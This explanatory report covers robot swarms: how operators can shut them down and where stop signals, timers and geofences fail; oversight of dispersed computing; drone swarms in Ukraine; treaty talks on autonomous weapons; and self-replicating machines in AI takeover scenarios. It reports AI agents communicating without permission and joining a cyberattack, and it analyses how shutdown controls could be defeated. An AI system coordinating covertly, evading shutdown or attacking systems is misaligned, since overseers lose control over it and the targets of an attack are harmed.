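When it works, a radio signal is the quickest way to stop a swarm. Even leaderless robots can have a stop signal. Communications of the ACM reports that a central controller could pause Harvard's Kilobots or give them new instructions, although it would take no part in their normal work. But a signal can't reach robots out of range, and an enemy can jam or imitate it. The OFFSET robots lost contact whenever they entered a building. Each kind of robot also needs a safe way to respond to the signal. A ground robot can switch off its motors, but a drone has to hover, land or fly home, and 100 drones flying home at once may collide.

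Designers can instead use an expiry timer, which stops a robot unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Jamming then stops the swarm rather than preventing operators from stopping it. The timer's length is hard to choose. With a one-minute timer, a drone flying at ten metres a second can travel 600 metres after its last contact. A five-second timer reduces the distance to 50 metres but would halt robots during brief radio failures, which were common for the OFFSET teams. An attacker who can forge the permission or alter the robot's clock can keep the robot running.

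Geographic limits, or geofences, keep a robot inside an approved area. They need no contact with the operator, but the robot must be able to determine its position. Satellite navigation works poorly indoors, and a false signal can make a robot that has crossed the boundary calculate that it is still inside. If robots stop whenever they lose their position, anyone with a jammer can stop the swarm. A geofence also does not prevent harm within the permitted area.

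Dependence on supplied power is harder to bypass with software. A Crazyflie that cannot recharge comes down within about seven minutes, and the Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobot stops when the lamp powering it goes out. Robots can still do damage until their stored energy runs out. Cutting off power also fails if they can draw it from sunlight or somebody else's chargers.

Combining several shutdown methods is safer than relying on one, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a stop signal, a timer and a geofence each fail on 5 percent of robots. If the failures are independent, all three fail on about one robot in 8,000. If all three depend on the same processor in each robot, a single software error could disable them across the whole swarm, which is called a common-cause failure. For robots that can carry the extra weight, a small separate circuit that cuts the motors is safer.

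### Data centres and dispersed computing

Some proposals for overseeing AI concentrate on data centres because these are few, large and easy to find. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can detect and measure large collections of AI chips and deny people access to them, partly because few companies make the most advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

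Small robots could not easily replace a data centre for training on that scale. The estimate that a nano-drone could write 2.5 tokens a second implies that it could perform about five billion operations a second. A million such drones would need 63 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. More efficient chips could shorten this greatly, but the drones would still have too little memory and radio capacity to train a large model together.

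Larger machines come closer. If a driverless car's computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, a million cars could do the arithmetic in a little over a day. But if they were training a model with 100 billion parameters and had to exchange two bytes per parameter after each round, each exchange would take more than four hours over a link of 100 megabits a second. Training needs many thousands of rounds. Researchers are developing methods that exchange results less often, so communication may become less of a barrier.

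It is much easier to spread the running of a finished model across many machines than to spread its training. Once an engineer has copied a small model onto every robot, the robots keep working even if the data centre that trained it closes. Inspectors who monitor only large data centres would also miss robots that follow simple local rules, since those rules need hardly any computing to write or run. To oversee such swarms, governments would have to watch the robots' factories, radios and batteries, and the places where people use the robots.

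The operator of a centrally directed swarm can inspect and change its plan at the centre, and a regulator can require the owner to keep records. The centre is also an attractive target for hijackers, so it needs strong protection and possibly a backup computer. Each backup improves reliability but adds another machine to find and switch off. If the robots switch to local rules when they lose contact, as Zhou and Hunt propose, turning off the centre may change how they behave without stopping them.

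Software agents can also act as a group without bodies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large number of AI agents had communicated without permission and that many of them had joined in a cyberattack. Such agents can multiply and exchange messages within seconds, while each additional robot needs materials, assembly and power. But software agents stop when their computers are shut down, whereas a flying robot with its own program and battery may keep flying after people decide to switch the system off.

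## Drone swarms in war

By late 2026, small groups of drones that coordinate with one another had fought in Ukraine, usually with an operator choosing the targets. In the best-documented case, three drones fly together. Armies have launched hundreds of drones in a night, but most of those were individually piloted or flew preprogrammed routes. This difference matters because the fear that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction assumes that a few people could direct a very large number of drones.

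### Many drones, or drones that coordinate

No treaty defines a drone swarm. The Pakistani think tank IPRI (2025) cites an American military definition under which the members of a swarm coordinate and fight as a whole. Many attacks that news reports call swarms would not meet this definition. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine and gives Russia's Shahed attacks as the usual example. A Shahed is a one-way attack drone that weighs about 200 kilograms and typically flies to coordinates set before launch. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine on one night in September 2025. Their number strained the defences, but a Shahed on a fixed route flies independently of the others.

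Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator, so the attack was not a swarm in this sense either.

The simplest real coordination keeps the members of a group from all attacking the same target. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* notes that Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has done this for more than 20 years. When a crew fires several, the first attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. More advanced groups share what they find and redivide the work when they lose a member.

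### Ukraine's swarm software

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, makes software that lets one operator control a scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit was using groups of three drones in combat and that others had used up to eight. A three-drone mission took a crew of three, or one person per drone, instead of the nine people it would otherwise have needed. According to The Straits Times, the company says it has tested groups of up to 25.

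Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says its swarm technology has been in combat since April 2024. RBC-Ukraine's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США*, a July 2026 report based on the company's information, puts the total at over 100,000 combat missions, which would be about 120 a day. In *NATO Drones* (September 2026), Fink and Westlake urged the alliance to follow Ukraine's example quickly, a recommendation in which Fink has a commercial interest.

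Ukrainian officials are more cautious. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (May 2026), the director of the defence ministry's AI centre says swarms are in the "test phase", and the armed forces' deputy commander-in-chief says the projects are not yet large-scale. Both accounts could be true if most of the 100,000 missions used Swarmer's software without drones coordinating as a group, but the published total does not separate coordinated missions from the rest.

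Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika, Ukrainian for "apiary". Its drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had been very effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individually piloted drones. This is one user's judgement, not backed by a count of attacks or losses.

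The most official account, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only for the final minutes. The ministry says that deliveries by the battalion using the system doubled within a month, but it does not give the number of drones or rule out other causes, such as better weather or more aircraft.

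### Russia, Israel, China and the United States

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, using only cameras and wing colours, so radio jamming cannot interrupt their coordination. According to The Straits Times, the colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and draw those behind it out of order too.

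According to The Straits Times, Israel was the first to use a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. How those drones communicated remains unclear, so it is hard to tell whether they coordinated among themselves or simply sent their pictures to the same soldiers.

China has fought no major war since 1979, so the evidence on its drone swarms comes from tests. In 2017 the state news agency Xinhua reported that a state-owned electronics group had flown 119 fixed-wing drones together. In January 2026 state television claimed that one soldier could supervise more than 200. Neither figure shows how a swarm would perform against an enemy jamming its radios and shooting at it.

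The best-known American test took place in October 2016, when three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation when members dropped out. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years, but news reports at the deadline said only hundreds had been delivered.

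The Pentagon has since concentrated on how one person can command many drones. In January 2026 it opened a competition, with $100 million in prizes, for "orchestrator" software that would turn a commander's aim, stated in ordinary language, into instructions for the drones. One person had already directed 174 robots in the OFFSET exercises, where the enemy was simulated, so a demonstration with more robots would add little. The harder test is whether the commander still understands what the drones are doing once some of them have stopped reporting.

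| Case | Drones | What software decided | What people decided | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually three | How the bombers attack | The target | Six fewer people per mission |
| Pasika, Ukraine | No figure given | The route and the wait over the area | The targets and when to strike | Stopped massed assaults, according to one operator |
| Cargo groups, Ukraine | No figure given | Routes and spacing | The destination and the final minutes | Deliveries doubled in a month, according to the ministry |
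| V2U, Russia | No figure given | When the next drone takes over a target | The order of attack | None published |
| Gaza, 2021 | No figure given | Unclear | Unclear | Used to find rocket crews |
| China, 2017 | 119 | Flight in formation | The test plan | Test only |
| Perdix, United States, 2016 | 103 | Formation and collective decisions | The mission | Test only |

### Why military drones stay large

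None of these cases involved insect-sized robots. A weapon has to carry something heavy over a useful distance, and both requirements favour larger machines. By the standard formula for hovering, a drone carrying its own weight in cargo needs 2.8 times as much power as it does unloaded and stays up about a third as long. Even with no load, a Crazyflie flying at ten metres a second in still air would cover only about four kilometres, one way, on one battery charge.

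The smallest drone in wide military use, the Norwegian-designed Black Hornet, carries cameras and no weapon. One version weighs 33 grams and flies for about 25 minutes. A Black Hornet costs far more than the much larger quadcopters that Ukrainian units buy for a few hundred dollars. Those quadcopters are cheap because they share parts with hobby drones that factories make in huge numbers. So far in this war, mass production has affected price more than size has, although Flynn and Lem expected small machines to be cheap because they were small.

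The groups are small because three drones are enough for one to search and two to attack, and an operator can follow all three. Each additional drone needs a battery, a launch site, someone to prepare it and a share of the radio channel. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that automates drones, told AFP that swarms are "completely overrated". His company wants to make very large numbers of drones autonomous, but he doubts that they gain enough from coordinating.

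### Jamming and the case for onboard autonomy

Electronic jamming is the strongest practical reason to let drones make more decisions on board. A jammer can cut the link between pilot and drone or block satellite navigation signals. Two kinds of software reduce the drone's need for contact with its pilot. One navigates by recognising the ground below instead of using satellites, and the other follows a target the pilot has already chosen, so the drone can complete an attack after the link fails.

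Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jammers don't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps full control throughout the flight. But each drone still needs a pilot, and several flying close together could tangle their fibres. The Ukrainian cargo drones navigate by themselves but rely on what the ministry calls secure communications to stay oriented under jamming.

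Jamming also hurts swarms more than single autonomous drones. A lone drone that can see its target doesn't need a radio, but most swarms use radio to divide the work. Designers can let the drones watch one another, as with the V2U, or give each enough computing power to continue alone. In the second case, jamming splits the swarm into separate weapons that the operator may be unable to recall.

### Defences against groups

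A large group of drones can overwhelm a defence that works on one target at a time. A gun that needs ten seconds for each drone can stop only six in a minute, however many arrive. Ukraine combines many kinds of defence, including jammers, guns, missiles, nets over roads and cheap drones that ram other drones. When Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025, Ukraine's air force reported stopping over 90 percent of them, but more than 50 got through.

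A high-power microwave beam can disable every unprotected drone within it at once, by inducing currents that upset or burn out their electronics. In August 2025 the American maker Epirus announced that its system had brought down 49 drones with a single pulse. A manufacturer's own demonstration is weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in combat, and such beams have a short range. But uniformity makes a swarm more vulnerable to them. If every drone has the same circuit board, a pulse that disables one will probably disable its neighbours, which is a common-cause failure that an enemy can produce deliberately.

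Most interceptor drones need a pilot, so if attackers automate and defenders do not, a small attacking team could keep a large defending team busy. Armies are therefore likely to automate their defences too, which would leave people on both sides less time to notice a mistake.

### Whether armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The campaigners showed it in Geneva during talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, a company unveils palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill their assigned targets. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and made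 smaller.

Russell argues that weapons that find their own targets would let a small group kill on a scale that otherwise takes an army. A million rifles need a million soldiers, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or desert. Autonomous weapons don't need a person to guide each one, so a small group could launch as many as it could buy. Russell adds that, unlike a nuclear bomb, such weapons could leave buildings intact and select their victims, for example by age or ethnicity. An aggressor could also use a few at first and more later, without crossing an obvious threshold.

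Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a paper for a US Air Force research centre. He limited the claim to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous. He argues that these are weapons of mass destruction because they can cause mass harm and cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Russell worries instead that the weapons would be too selective. Both could be right about the same machine, because a weapon programmed to attack a certain kind of person will also attack people who resemble the targets.

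A larger swarm would make more errors. If each of 1,000 drones chooses one target and 1 percent of the choices are wrong, the swarm makes ten wrong attacks on average. If all the drones run the same recognition software, something unusual about one crowd or vehicle could mislead hundreds of them at once. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, an academic article on military robotics, also reports a concern that interactions within a swarm or between rival swarms make unpredictable events more likely and could escalate a conflict.

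Paul Scharre argued in an IEEE Spectrum article in December 2017 that the film relied on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that states could not keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on that scale. He found all four doubtful or worse. Small drones carry little and do not fly far, so the attackers would have to bring them close to their targets. Simple barriers such as netting would stop many of them.

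Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine a month later. They pointed out that armies and companies were already developing much of the technology, and argued that weapons made in large numbers tend to spread. Their best point is that an army can protect a base with nets, guns and jammers, but no government can protect every street that way, and having to live behind barriers would itself be a serious harm to the population.

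The war in Ukraine has weakened Scharre's first objection. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024, so factories can produce small flying weapons in the numbers that Russell had in mind. Most of those drones had pilots, however, which has limited how many could attack at once. The September 2025 attack, with more than 800 large drones and decoys, killed at least four people. The toll was low largely because of air defences, warnings and shelters, and because many Shaheds are aimed at infrastructure. Still, the attack shows that a large number of drones can fall far short of mass killing when the target country is prepared.

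Reliability is the remaining obstacle. Fink told AFP that his company cannot yet trust the technology to judge whether a target is relevant, and that people should remain in control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. But reliability protects civilians only if the user cares about hitting the right people. An attacker who wanted to terrorise a city could accept an error rate that no lawful army would.

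Having a person control a drone is not enough to protect civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots, who could see their victims on a screen, had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region, killing nearly 150. The commission called the attacks crimes against humanity.

In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. No swarm used so far has been nearly that destructive. A future one might be, if it no longer needed an operator for every few drones and could get past a city's defences. Russell's argument about scale is sound, but the weapon it describes is still only a possibility. The hardest part to build would be reliable target selection, which users willing to kill indiscriminately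 could do without. Controls would also be harder to enforce than those on nuclear weapons, because drones need no rare material and a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", the principle that people must understand and direct the use of force well enough to be held responsible for it. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so any party can block them.

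A Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems. At the March 2026 session, the number of states willing to start negotiations based on the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians.

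The experts agreed on a non-binding report on the night of 4 September, but only after major concessions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair removing a paragraph on manufacturing because some states thought its wording sounded like a treaty. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomes the report but sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wants each state to decide how it controls its own weapons. Both transcripts are unofficial and machine-generated.

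The Review Conference considered the report in November and gave the experts two more years to prepare an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

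Support is wider at the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed that December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a new resolution. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC wants that instrument to be binding. Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to adopt a treaty, but a majority that large could start talks outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main makers of military drones might stay out.

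### How the drafts treat weapons that act as a group

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft with which the experts began their final year, defines an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. It does not use the word "swarm", but a control vehicle and its hundred drones could count as one system under this definition. A hundred drones that each had a pilot would not be covered. A swarm of simple units is harder to classify, because it has no shared computer and each drone could be a separate system.

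The classification matters because the draft calls for limits on how many engagements a system may carry out autonomously, for how long and over what area. If the limit were five engagements per system, a swarm of 100 drones could make five attacks if it counted as one system, but 500 if each drone counted separately. In the second case, a rule meant to restrict the scale of an operation would not limit the growth in numbers that worries Russell and Kallenborn.

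Under the same draft, states should make sure people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A timer that disables the drones could satisfy this on its own, even if the swarm no longer responds to its operator. The draft also bars a system from "significantly" changing its mission without human intervention. Acheson (2026) notes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that this wording worried some observers. If drones redistribute targets among themselves after losing a member, a commander might call it routine even though a lawyer might see it as a new decision about whom to attack.

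The experts changed the definition again before September, and the chair explained the result in an unofficial United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. His explanation suggests that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system chooses among the tanks it finds, the definition applies. On this reading, the rules might not cover Ukrainian systems whose operators select each target, but they would cover the same software given a broader instruction.

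The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that were not in the draft that went to the experts' last session. Both would apply to swarms of any size. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people, which would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus that soldiers used in the morning, because it may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it.

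## Molecular machines, self-replication and AI takeover scenarios

An army can launch only as many drones as factories have built. A self-replicating machine, which could make working copies of itself from supplied or gathered materials, would escape that limit because one would be enough to start with. Self-replication features in many scenarios in which very small machines threaten the whole world, including some in which an AI uses them to take power from people. Living cells replicate, but nobody has built a non-living machine that does so from raw materials, so claims about how fast one could spread rest mostly on calculation.

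### Drexler's molecular assembler

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known proposal for molecular machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), when he was a research affiliate of the MIT laboratory where Flynn and Brooks worked on gnat robots. His central device, the molecular assembler, would build an object a few atoms at a time by pressing reactive molecules against chosen points on it. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and pick ingredients that will join only in the right places. An assembler would control directly where the molecules join, a method called mechanosynthesis. Assemblers are themselves made of atoms, so with the right instructions they could build more assemblers.

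Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed doing this work in a factory instead. Molecular conveyor belts carry the ingredients, tiny arms join them into parts, and larger arms join the parts into products. Most of the machinery is made of stiff, carbon-rich materials similar to diamond. Drexler calculated that an arm of four million atoms could place a molecule about a million times a second, and that a complete system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

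The computers that control the factory could be mechanical. Rods with knobs, each about a nanometre wide, slide in channels. When one rod slides forward, its knob blocks a second rod that crosses its path, and when it slides back, the second rod can move. The first rod acts as a switch for the second, and enough crossing rods can perform any logical operation. Drexler chose rods because their behaviour is easier to calculate than that of very small electronics, and he did not claim they would make the best computer.

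He estimated that one logic gate would take up about ten cubic nanometres and that a computer could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt. With the 100 nanowatts available to the Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobot, such a computer could carry out a billion instructions a second. If each instruction did one arithmetic operation, the robot could do the arithmetic for one token of a billion-parameter language model in two seconds instead of 50 minutes. If a stored bit needed as much room as a gate, the whole model would fill less than a ten-thousandth of the robot's body. A swarm of microrobots that each reason in language would probably need computers about this small and efficient.

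No one has built such a computer. Drexler had measurements of the stiffness of diamond and the forces between molecules, but he could only calculate the speed, energy use, error rate and production time of his machines. Such calculations can show that a part would work if built, but they give little guidance on how to make the first one.

### The Drexler and Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men debate the point.

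Smalley's original objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. He reasoned that to control a reaction, the machine would have to hold the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was adding. Fingers made of atoms would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms are held in place by bonds to their neighbours. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells.

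Smalley agreed that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry. The Foresight Institute, co-founded by Drexler, presents this as a change of position, and it does largely undercut his argument about fingers. But Smalley then argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones.

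Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction would do the job that water does around an enzyme. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water. He also said that computers and spare parts would deal with errors and breakdowns, as they do in ordinary factories.

Smalley overstated his case when he claimed that controlled synthesis needs water. In the 1980s, Alexander Klibanov and colleagues at MIT had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a 2004 letter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim. The lack of endorsements doesn't mean that scientists thought Drexler's factories would work.

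The hardest question was how many reactions an assembler could perform reliably. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but rarely the desired one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that the reactions that would work made up "a very, very short list". Drexler thought that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong ones apart, and that a designer could choose other ingredients when a reaction failed. He expected millions of steps a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches.

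This point is decisive because an assembler that can replicate needs a list long enough to cover every part of itself. Neither man could settle it with an experiment. Drexler also argued from scale that parts a million times smaller move back and forth a million times as often. That is sound for the motion of the arms, but it does not show that the chemistry could keep up.

Even if Smalley's finger objections are correct, they don't fully support his conclusion. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the objections apply to mechanosynthesis and not to self-replication, which bacteria achieve without mechanosynthesis.

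Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds that molecular manufacturing might eventually achieve. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, later found little consensus on whether it was feasible.

### DNA devices, designed proteins and positioned atoms

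Since 2003, chemists have built working versions of several things that Drexler described, but these don't work together as a factory. Many use DNA, because its strands pair up by simple rules that let them fold into planned shapes. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a molecular assembly line. A DNA "walker" moved past three stations, each of which could add a gold particle to it or not, so the line could make eight different products. In 2017 researchers at the California Institute of Technology made a DNA robot that sorted molecules on a surface. It took about five minutes per step, whereas Drexler's arm would make 300 million placements in that time.

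In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that links amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. A ring moves along a molecular thread and picks up three amino acids one after another. Each bond takes about 12 hours to form, while a bacterial ribosome can add about 20 amino acids a second.

Protein design has advanced most. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and his group has made protein axles and rotors as well as new enzymes. This supports the route Drexler proposed in 1981, which starts with engineered proteins and uses them to build better tools. But these proteins are designed to work in water, as Smalley said such tools would be, and nobody has used them to build the dry machinery that Drexler's route is supposed to lead to.

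Experiments with single atoms come closest to mechanosynthesis. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. In 2003 a Japanese team pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, using only mechanical force. Researchers at the University of Alberta later wrote 192 bits of data by removing and replacing hydrogen atoms on silicon. These results show that a positioned tip can make and break chosen bonds. But the tip is part of a large laboratory instrument that works in a vacuum at very low temperature, and it has produced patterns on surfaces rather than machine parts.

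### Twenty doublings and what stops them

Twenty doublings turn a gram into about a tonne. This takes five and a half hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling, or 20 years at one doubling a year. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calculated that one replicator copying itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but their supply of chemicals would run out long before then.

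Energy also runs short early. Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules if the design doesn't try to save energy. At that rate, a gram of replicators copying itself in 1,000 seconds needs 100 watts, about what a bright old-fashioned light bulb uses. By the last of the 20 doublings, half a tonne of replicators needs 50 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Nearly all the waste energy becomes heat, which the replicators must also get rid of.

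The scarcest material also limits how fast replicators can copy themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) compared the published designs for diamond-like machines with the composition of living things. The designs contain up to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains 0.2 percent, so replicators feeding on living matter might take up to 41 times longer to copy themselves because they would need to collect enough sulphur. Designers could reduce the delay by using less sulphur.

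Copying errors can stop growth. If a machine has n atoms and each goes in the wrong place with probability e, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − e)ⁿ. Freitas estimated that a simple replicator would need about 70 million atoms. With one error per million placements, perfect copies would essentially never occur. With one per hundred million, about half the copies would be perfect. Cells survive at much higher error rates because they can work with some faulty parts and replace them. An artificial machine would need similar tolerance.

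Freitas and Merkle add that replicators would probably wear out after a limited number of copies, or have to switch to other work. A population keeps growing only if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy before it fails.

### Freitas's analysis of runaway replicators

Drexler used the term "grey goo" for replicators that would escape and turn living things into more replicators. Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate of how fast this could happen. He assumed that the machines already existed, could digest any living matter and were made largely of carbon. The world's living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon.

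Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds could use up this carbon in just over two hours if nothing slowed them. They would also have to spread across the globe to reach it. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need about a month from a single starting point, or hours if they started from many places.

Waste heat was a stricter limit. Using the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas calculated how much the machines would warm the Earth's surface. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days. If the machines warmed it by only about 4 degrees, roughly what he considered immediately detectable, the process would take about 20 months. This may be an underestimate, because his table gives 20 months for the final doubling alone, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited period lasts about twice as long.

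The result depends heavily on the energy assumed per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling at the same warming would take two months. At 0.1 megajoules, which Drexler thought possible in principle, it would take 14 hours. Freitas considered such efficiency unlikely in early machines, because even after a very long period of evolution, plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

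Freitas concluded that governments could detect the replicators in time and destroy them with other nanorobots. Critics on internet mailing lists disputed this within days. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed an objection by the computer scientist Hal Finney, who found it inconsistent to assume that the defenders could inspect every cell on the planet while the attackers were less efficient than green plants. Bradbury (2000) replied that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. McCluskey (2000) doubted that all of the heat would slow the replicators down.

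Finney's objection is strong against the defence Freitas described, but detecting runaway replication is easier than stopping it, so Bradbury could also be right. One of Freitas's variants also weakens his conclusion. Airborne replicators powered by sunlight would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another, but he estimated that only three and a half hours would pass between a 1 percent dimming of the sun and darkness. More sensitive dust monitors might give earlier warning, if someone developed them.

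Freitas thought foraging replicators were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take long, deliberate effort. He still recommended infrared monitoring by satellite and an immediate moratorium on building them from non-living parts.

### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that making useful products does not require free-living replicators. They proposed a desktop factory with machines fixed in place, like those in *Nanosystems*. It takes purified chemicals and power from outside and can build another factory when a user instructs it to. Its parts cannot escape and replicate in the wild, because none of them can gather raw materials, break them down or carry out the whole manufacturing process alone.

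In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that systems without self-replicating machines are simpler and more efficient. This is plausible, since a free-living replicator must carry its own chemical plant, power supply and instructions, while a factory can keep them in one place. A related safeguard is Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a computer sends each step to many small machines that do not store the full instructions. The machines form a centrally directed swarm, and turning off the computer would stop them from replicating.

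Phoenix and Drexler's argument suggests that an accident is unlikely, but it does not rule out someone building a dangerous replicator on purpose. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also concludes that such replicators would have to be designed deliberately, and calls it highly uncertain whether they are possible. Fixed factories could also multiply quickly. If each could build another in a day and its owner could supply enough chemicals and power, one factory would become about a million in 20 days. The owner could then make weapons very quickly, which Drexler came to consider a more serious risk than grey goo.

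### What has actually replicated

Engineers have built several artificial systems that copy themselves, but people supplied most of what the copying needed.

| System | What it did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cubes, Cornell University, 2005 | A robot of four cubes built another in about two and a half minutes | Finished cubes with motors and processors, and electricity |
| RepRap 3D printer, 2008 | Printed many of its own plastic parts | Plastic, motors, electronics and assembly by hand |
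| Bacterium with a minimal synthetic genome, 2016 | Divided about every three hours with 473 genes | A rich broth, and an existing cell to receive the genome |
| DNA rafts, New York University, 2017 | Made over seven million copies of a pattern in 24 cycles | Ready-made rafts, and heat and ultraviolet light in each cycle |

The pattern on the DNA rafts multiplied by about 1.93 each cycle, close to perfect doubling, which would have produced 16.8 million copies. But the pattern was copied onto rafts that the researchers had already made, so growth would have ended when these ran out.

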